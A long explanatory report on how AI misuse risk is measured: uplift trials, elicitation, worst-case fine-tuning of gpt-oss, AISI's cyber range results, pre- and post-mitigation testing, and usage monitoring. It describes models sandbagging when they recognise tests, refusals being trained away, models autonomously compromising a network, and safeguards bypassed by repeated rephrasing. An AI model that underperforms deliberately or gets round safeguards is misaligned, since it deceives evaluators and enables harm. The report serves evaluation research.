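An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, and the people of most concern are rare. Suppose a model makes no difference to 99 people in 100, but the last one, who would certainly have failed without it, is certain to succeed with it. The average success rate rises by one percentage point, perhaps from 5% to 6%. A trial would need more than 8,000 people in each group to detect that rise reliably, by the calculation in the next part.

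Trials with skilled participants would address a different threat, but they will be substantially harder to run, according to METR's account of the Active Site trial. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure. In law, one interviewee studied students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

### Why rare success makes trials expensive

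The three kinds of validity leave out whether a trial has enough participants. The guidelines treat this as a fourth kind, statistical conclusion validity. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, a standard approximation for the size of each group is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 5% success rate from 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The same doubling takes far fewer people when success is common:

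| Success without and with the model | People needed per group | Expected successes in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2% | 2,320 | 23, 46 |
| 5%, 10% | 430 | 22, 43 |
| 20%, 40% | 80 | 16, 32 |

The expected number of successes is similar in each row. To detect a doubling in the success rate, a trial needs roughly 20 successes in one group and 40 in the other, so researchers must recruit more people when success is rarer.

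The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. At that rate, a trial with 430 people per group would cost nearly $11 million. The total would probably be lower, since some costs, such as designing the tasks, do not grow with the number of participants. But METR describes the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked full-time on the Active Site trial for more than a year.

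Stricter standards require more people. With the guidelines' 0.5% threshold for new claims and the same 80% chance of detection, a trial needs about 730 people per group to tell 5% from 10%. With Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, a 5% threshold and a 95% chance of detection, it needs about 715, though they don't require that chance of detecting every doubling. Their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about is a fivefold increase, and fewer than 80 people per group are enough to tell 5% from 25%. A developer therefore has to specify how large an increase would change its decision before anyone can tell whether a trial is big enough.

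### Counting partial progress

Researchers can get more information from the same people by measuring progress partway through a task. Suppose 50% of the control group and 65% of the model group reach the midpoint, and one in ten of those people then finishes. Detecting the difference at the midpoint would take about 170 people per group. Detecting the difference in final success rates, 5% versus 6.5%, would take about 3,800.

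The difference is 15 percentage points at the midpoint but only 1.5 at the end. Treating the larger figure as the model's effect on success would overstate that effect tenfold. A model might also help with early steps, such as finding materials, but not with later ones.

Comparing only the people who reach a given step can also mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 people reach the midpoint without the model, 65 of 100 reach it with the model, and five in each group finish. Among those who reached the midpoint, the completion rate is 10% without the model and about 8% with it. The model appears to hurt people in the second half, but it may simply have helped 15 weaker participants reach the midpoint.

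A segmented design avoids this by letting everyone attempt every part, even if they failed the one before. Each comparison then includes the full randomized groups. The trial is less realistic, though, because researchers have to help participants past mistakes that would have ended a real attempt. Measuring many steps also gives researchers more chances to find an effect by luck or to emphasize the most striking one. The guidelines therefore recommend naming one main outcome before the trial starts. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about overlooking a risk, and recommend reporting results both with and without a correction for multiple comparisons.

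### Describing behaviour or testing for an effect

The recommendation to use segments comes from *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly gave five the internet and five the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. The task, which took three days, was to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

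On their first attempt, one person in the control group and three in the AI group completed all three days. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four, but laboratory analysis confirmed the product for only two people in the control group and three in the AI group. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group's results may overstate what people could do with the internet alone.

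The pilot provided almost no information about the size of the uplift, but the researchers learned a good deal by watching people use the models. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, the model often told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that instructions for particular equipment might be a good place for safeguards.

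From this experience they argue that people and circumstances vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather record the number and type of mistakes at each stage and describe how AI changes what people do. They add that regulators and developers do not currently use these studies to make yes-or-no decisions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite position. Its 33 guidelines draw on clinical trials, economics, psychology and software engineering. They include registering the hypotheses and analysis in advance, calculating the sample size, blinding the graders, tracking who used AI, reporting harms and sharing the data. The paper rejects a reduced version for smaller teams, arguing that strength in one area, such as a large sample or good randomization, cannot make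 up for a gap in another, such as measuring the wrong outcome. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 produces better studies.

The two positions overlap, since one of the 33 guidelines is to collect recordings, chat logs and interviews that explain how an effect arose. Such material also has a practical benefit, because a team that can recruit only ten participants can still learn something by watching them closely. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The main obstacles to research with people were time, money and access to participants, and methods that include interviews or observation stood out as valued but underused.

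Romero-Severson and colleagues have the better argument when the task is new or the budget is small. A pilot should show where people fail, whether the instructions make sense and how many people succeed without AI. A significance test on ten people adds little, and readers may mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of safety.

Their argument is weaker when a result will support a decision about release. Developers do use uplift results this way. Anthropic set numerical limits for its planning trial, and Amazon retrained a model after its own trial found material uplift. In such cases developers need to know whether the effect is larger than a stated amount, and they cannot judge that from a description of behaviour. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which reverse the usual burden of proof. Researchers state in advance the largest effect they would accept, and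 claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. For instance, the Active Site trial's interval for its main outcome excluded a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule for sample size shows why description alone is not enough. They suggest making the AI group about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have 100 people. They justify this size as a way to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but the chance of giving up does not determine how often uplift occurs. Even if uplift occurs in 1% of people, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and without a comparison the researchers could not tell whether AI had caused it.

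A large trial can measure how often participants succeed and also help explain why they fail. Because Active Site's team kept detailed notebooks and chat logs as well as counting successes, a later analysis was able to trace many failures in the cloning task to wrong materials.

Secrecy makes it harder to judge a trial by either standard. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave out basics such as whether participants had a day or a week. Full data sharing would require publishing every prompt and answer, which could help attackers if the trial was weapons-related. Interviewees therefore proposed giving vetted reviewers more detail than the public. That seems a reasonable exception to the guidelines, but it does not justify leaving out the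 time limit or the number of participants.

### Results that age

A trial measures particular models used by particular people at one time. By the time researchers publish it, developers have usually released better models and people have become more used to AI. Repeating the study six months later with the same participants would not isolate the effect of a new model, because their skills would have changed too.

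METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on every release. Adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are in place. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and that the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Neither assumption is safe when a developer publishes a model's weights.

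Vaccaro and colleagues would instead predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using weights estimated from earlier trials. This would be quick, but there are too few comparable trials to estimate the weights well, and strong benchmark scores led many people to expect more uplift than Active Site found. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to find the exact points where AI helps, then building tests for later models from them. That looks more promising because the tests would be based on what people needed in the trials. Such tests could show that a new model no longer gives a particular piece of bad advice, but they couldn't show whether a novice would ask for the advice or follow it.

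One interviewee said that studies often mix up how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using it. Safety decisions often depend on this later performance, which a short trial does not measure.

Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI, 8% succeed with a model after a four-hour course, and 20% would succeed with it after six months of practice. An ordinary trial would measure an increase of three percentage points. A trial that added a group with six months of practice would measure an increase of 15 points for that group, and two years of practice might add more, especially if other companies built useful tools around the model. Researchers can get an earlier indication of what practice could achieve by looking at the best participants or giving some people expert help with prompts. These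 results would still be forecasts, since nobody can give participants two years of experience with an unreleased model.

The distinction matters most for models with downloadable weights. Users of an online service will probably have moved to a newer model within two years, and the developer can change its safeguards at any time. Downloaded weights stay the same while their users become more skilled, so a developer who measures only what beginners can do with them today may seriously underestimate the risk of releasing them.

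## Tests of the most a model can do

A trial shows what its participants achieve in the time they have, but a released model will also reach people with better tools, more practice and more determination. So developers also test the model directly to find the best performance it can give.

The result of a maximum-capability test depends heavily on how hard the testers try to get the model to perform well. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for several kinds of misuse. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and procedures improved performance as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have. A tester who types in a question and grades the first answer may therefore be measuring a much weaker system than the one a skilled user will have.

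### The inability argument

An attacker may be able to do every step of a project except one. If a model at its best can't do that step either, releasing it should add little risk from that attacker. Researchers call this an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define it as the claim that a system cannot do something even without any safeguards. Such a claim is simpler to defend than one about safeguards, because nobody has to show that a filter will withstand every attempt to get round it. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on inability arguments.

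Goemans and colleagues work through the argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer lists ways the model could contribute to harm, each with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. It starts with those that need the least skill, since a model that can't help with easy attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.
2. It chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that call for the same skills. For cyberattacks these are often capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
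3. It tests the model on the proxy tasks, either alone or with people using it.
4. It checks whether the model lets any attacker perform like a more skilled one, for example whether a technical person with no security training could match an apprentice in the field.

Each step relies on assumptions that may be false. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the standard argument assumes that further training reliably brings out the model's abilities, that the testers are about as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm, and that the model will stay incapable as people modify it. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, and propose watching for them after release. Such monitoring works less well for a model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

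The argument can fail even if every test is accurate. Suppose a project has two steps, and a novice manages the first 5% of the time and the second 50% of the time, for an overall success rate of 2.5%. A model manages the first step 90% of the time and never manages the second. The model scores zero on the whole project, but a novice who uses it for the first step and does the second unaided succeeds 45% of the time. Testers can guard against this by scoring each step separately or by including people in the test.

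There is also a limit to how much a run of failures can prove. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it the evidential ceiling, meaning the most that one result can shift the odds between a dangerous model and an acceptable one. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in 1% of attempts and an acceptable one never would. The dangerous model would still fail 100 independent attempts in a row 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 failures shift the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of only 2.7. It takes about 300 failures to shift them by a factor of 20. If the dangerous model would succeed in only 0.1% of attempts, 100 failures hardly shift the odds. Rescoring the same results cannot raise these limits.

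### Drawing out a model's abilities

A low score supports an inability argument only if the testers tried hard to get the model to do well. Otherwise, the model can do at least as well as its score and may be able to do much better.

Testers first switch off the safeguards, because a model that refuses a question scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, on long written questions about biological threats. The released version scored 0% because it refused them, while human experts score about 20%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a version trained not to refuse and given extra training in biology scored higher than the experts.

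Next, testers write prompts that encourage the model to plan or break a task into parts, and they give it a command line or internet access. They may also put it inside a scaffold, a program that feeds results back to the model and prompts it for the next step, or have several copies criticize one another's work. Some of these improvements are cheap. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes experiments at Princeton University in which less than $36 of computing raised an agent's success rate on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40%. Of the five methods studied, rewriting the instructions after each failure showed the most potential.

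Testers also have to decide how long the model may work. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average.

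Later work at AISI suggests that tests with a small token budget underestimate the newest models most. *More compute, more capability* measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also made progress over the previous year appear about 60% faster. AISI concludes that if a score was still rising when the test stopped, it is only a lower bound, and recommends that testers publish the whole curve of scores against budget.

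More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of questions about health care, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An agent planning a biological experiment gets little such feedback until somebody does the experiment, so gains on cyber tasks may be a poor guide to gains in biology.

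Testers can't try every method, so they need a rule for when to stop. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires testers to match the resources available to the attackers in each threat model. This rule is sensible, but the review points out that the framework doesn't specify those resources. A lone amateur might spend $36 and a government millions, so a model could pass a test run on the amateur's budget but fail one run on the government's.

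### When repeated attempts add up

An attacker can use a model that succeeds only some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is about 92%.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 100 attempts |
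|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

This is a reason to set the threshold for concern well below reliable success. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests rating a model by the hardest level at which it succeeds in a preset share of attempts, such as 10%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

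However, the calculation applies to repeated attempts at one task, and test scores are usually averages over many tasks. Suppose a model's average score on a test is 5%. If it has a 5% chance on every task, it will solve about 92% of them when given 50 attempts at each. If it always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 5% with 50 attempts. Real models fall somewhere in between. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security challenges. A model with a 5% chance on each challenge would need about 27.

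The user must also be able to recognize a success. Wei notes that someone breaking into a computer system gets a clear signal when the attack works. But a novice with 50 answers about a failed experiment, two or three of them right, may be unable to tell which to follow. Choosing the most common answer did not improve gpt-oss's scores on the two biology tests where Wallace and colleagues tried it.

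The attacker must also be free to try again after each failure. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, the total chance of success is only about 34%, however long the attacker is willing to continue. Wallace and colleagues thought that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but that the need for so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Laboratory attempts use up materials and can take weeks, so making 50 of them is a far bigger undertaking than running a program 50 times.

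Where the calculation does apply, the average cost of a success may matter more than the success rate. Irregular proposes calculating this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt and a 5% success rate, each success costs $200 on average, which would deter very few serious attackers.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a test of the released version is weak evidence of what a determined user could do with it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained its own harmful versions, which it did not release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger model up to the company's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that threshold means giving novices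 meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

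The training raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. It made almost no difference in cybersecurity, where the original model had not refused and web browsing rarely helped. On simulated networks, every model compared scored 0% unless it received hints.

To determine whether the trained gpt-oss reached the "High" threshold, Wallace and colleagues compared its results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below it. In their own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one percentage point on one test and did worse on the others. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the threshold in either field. That conclusion depends on the earlier judgment of o3 being correct.

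The comparison with other open models was closer. The trained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, and on SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web browsing. But on most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as it was before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

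OpenAI's researchers had not given the rival models the same harmful training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could already do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the case for the release. Other limits of the test make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it could be. The harmful training used a fairly small dataset and simple tools, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. "Worst case" here therefore means the worst that one capable team found in 2025, and people can still combine the weights with tools that did not exist then.

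Wallace and colleagues also warn that risk can creep up across a series of open releases, and that comparing a model with existing open models cannot detect this. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Models that recognize a test

When testers elicit a model's capabilities, they usually assume that it is not deliberately underperforming. Researchers call such underperformance sandbagging, and it would undermine an argument that the model cannot do a task, even if the testers had done everything else well.

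Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces reasoning from OpenAI's o3 about whether its task was a test scenario. It also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. These experiments are good evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. They are much weaker evidence that any model has done so in a real test before release, because the researchers told the models about the restrictions.

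A method from clinical psychology might help to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. A person who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and a score of 17 or less would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. This check would miss a model that always picks the second option, because it will score close to chance if the right answers are evenly spread.

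Testers can also try to recover the hidden ability by training the model further or by adding random noise to its internal numbers, and adding noise has worked in some experiments. None of this is yet reliable enough to guarantee that a low score reflects the model's full ability. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't solve a task that requires an ability it lacks. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens claims that a model is safe much more than claims that it is dangerous.

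### Expert baselines and the Virology Capabilities Test

Testers usually decide whether a score is low by comparing it with the scores of human experts. If a model scored well below the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, a developer could argue that it was worse than a typical virologist at working out why an experiment had failed, and so could not replace one.

This would not have shown that the model was harmless. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success alone and a 10% chance with an experienced virologist to consult. If a model is no better than the virologist at anything the novice needs, it can add at most nine percentage points. The expert's score therefore limits the uplift, and the further the model scores below the expert, the lower that limit is.

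Once models outscored the experts, the limit disappeared. A model that troubleshoots better than the virologist might add more than nine points, or it might add nothing because the novice's main difficulty is something other than troubleshooting. The test can no longer distinguish between these possibilities, however high the score. Developers can still use it to compare models or notice a sudden jump in scores, but not to rule out risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments were unlikely to remain the main basis for safety claims in the long run.

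"Expert level" also means different things on different tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI set the bar on one protocol test at the 80th percentile of experts, which was 54%. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, it set the bar at 80%, which is how often the answer chosen by most experts was right. A group's most popular answer can be much more accurate than its members' own answers. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, the majority will be right 73% of the time. A model that scored 70% would be more accurate than the typical member but less accurate than the majority.

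Small groups add further uncertainty. For another test, OpenAI recruited 12 experts with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience, and again set the bar at the 80th percentile of their scores. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so one unusually strong or weak recruit could move the bar.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. They offer a checklist for designing and reporting baselines. A reader needs to know at least who the experts were, how many took part, how much time they had, which tools they could use and whether they had a reason to try hard. Without these details, a claim that a model is "better than experts" might mean only that it beat busy people who answered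 quickly outside their own specialism.

The same problem affects comparisons based on working time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so its figure of 14 hours for the leading models is only partly based on measured times.

### AISI's test on a hardened network

When models pass a test, testers build a harder one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The test soon stopped distinguishing the leading models from the rest. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, completed it in one of ten attempts in later tests by the US standards agency NIST.

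AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Its security controls were stronger than those in The Last Ones, and unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberate way in. The models started with access to the network but no login for the protected systems. They were told to gain administrative control of the research section and received no further help.

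AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
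| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 78%. The models also did original work, forming and testing hypotheses about the defences and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

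Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and ran entirely on its own machines, while most organizations now use cloud services.

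AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for a test of maximum ability, but it makes the result a poor guide to what the public could do with the models. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve performance, so even this result may understate the most the models can do.

The test is strong evidence that the models can break into a well-built network without human help. It doesn't measure uplift, because AISI didn't test how much the models could help a human attacker. Without the models, someone with no hacking skills could probably have done very little to this network, while a professional team might have got in at greater expense.

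Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that threshold is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the threshold, so OpenAI could no longer use the inability argument for these models in cybersecurity.

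Harder tests can still reveal some limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model's success rate was 63% at the Easy level, 30% at Medium, 39% at Hard and zero at Elite, the top level. It did better at Hard than at Medium, so the labels are an imperfect guide to what is difficult for a model. The failures at Elite are also weaker evidence of a limit if the model had only a few attempts.

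### Results with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model with its safeguards off to measure what it could do if they failed, or with them on to measure how well they hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish the results of both tests. At the time, most of the companies they examined published only one.

Bowen and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, shows why evaluators need to measure both a model's capability and how often it complies with dangerous requests. Each model answered about 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough to avoid refusals. When they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.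 Both models are now old, but the same pattern could occur with any pair of models.

If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards, a capable model can look harmless, as gpt-oss did when it scored 0% by refusing. But people may later get round the safeguards or steal the weights. Results without safeguards also give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in AISI's internal tests. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that the gap did not predict how soon open models would match the largest recent advances.

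If a developer publishes only the results of tests run without safeguards, nobody can tell how much protection the public version offers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But repeated attempts help people defeat safeguards too. If a user rephrased a request 20 times and each version had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 83% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts and restricts them further. A refusal rate alone can therefore make the protection look stronger or weaker than it is.

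Publishing full details of a dangerous ability could help attackers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends mandatory disclosure of both sets of results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for disclosure to the public. Bowen and colleagues suggest the public should at least learn whether a model has passed a threshold its developer set in advance. They also want government institutes to run their own tests of versions without safeguards, as AISI did with Astra.

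If a model is open-weight, the result without safeguards matters more, because users can remove the safeguards. If people can use the model only through its developer's service, both results matter, and testers need to repeat the test with safeguards whenever the developer changes its filters.

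## Records of how deployed models are used

Before a model is released, testers have to guess what people will try to do with it. Usage records show what people actually tried, which can include uses that nobody thought to test. The records also come from people pursuing their own aims rather than volunteers following instructions. But they consist of private conversations, and there are far too many for anyone to read.

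### Turning conversations into statistics

Anthropic analyses its users' conversations with Clio, a system it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations. A model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
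3. Another model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can start with writing in general and work down to one kind of story.

Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so its accuracy on them may be lower.

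The privacy protections are also imperfect. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 real conversations. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the system and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic has reported that outside auditors could not identify any users in the data it shared with researchers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider their kind of attack, and they doubt that any set of filters is enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

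Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it also removes the rare uses that matter most for safety. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it therefore turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to accounts. This is how the company found a network of automated accounts that were all asking for the same kind of text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

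OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages into categories that the researchers had chosen in advance. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. No researcher read the messages. A program removed identifying details, and a model then classified each message. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

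Chatterji and colleagues checked the model's classifications against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. This is a sensible way to avoid reading private messages, but the classifier may be more or less accurate on messages from ChatGPT's own users, because the two sets of conversations differ. For example, WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts.

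With a sample this large, classification errors matter much more than chance. The study put 4.2% of messages under computer programming. For a simple random sample of 1.1 million, the 95% interval would extend only about 0.04 percentage points either side of that figure. But if the classifier had wrongly put 1% of non-programming messages in that category, the true share would be about 3.2%.

### What the usage studies found

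By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Requests for practical guidance, information and help with writing made up about 77% of messages to its consumer version, and about 10% of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. The share related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, but total use grew so fast that work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

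Results from different developers are hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% figure for programming on ChatGPT with 33% in an earlier study of Claude. But the Claude study counted only conversations that might involve a work task, and Claude's users were probably different. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (October 2026) extended the ChatGPT figures to September 2026. The data still exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

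Anthropic publishes its usage figures in the *Economic Index*. The January 2026 edition counted more than 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of sampled conversations. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) classified what each conversation in the company's chat and office products had produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%).

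The June edition also replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The March edition used a sample from 5 to 12 February, so it could not have shown the rise in tax questions. A short sample could also miss a burst of misuse.

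Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom reported that AI had made their work faster. People who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may have learned from experience that delegating works well, or they may have been enthusiastic about AI from the start. Without random assignment, the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

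These studies describe ordinary use well but provide almost no information about dangerous use. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and everyone whose account OpenAI had banned, so someone who lost their account for using ChatGPT to plan an attack would not appear in the data.

### Five cases of biology research

Evidence about dangerous use comes mostly from developers' reports on accounts they have investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Five concern biology research that could have supported weapons development:

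| Subject of the research | What the user did with Claude | What the biological safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Asked for help with a grant application and later got help editing research papers | Blocked the requests about the application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Planned studies and analysed data over several weeks | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
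| The family of viruses that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms, mainly as medicines | Built a catalogue of molecules and a program to design new ones | Mostly did not block it |
| Toxins | Redesigned them by computer and wrote progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

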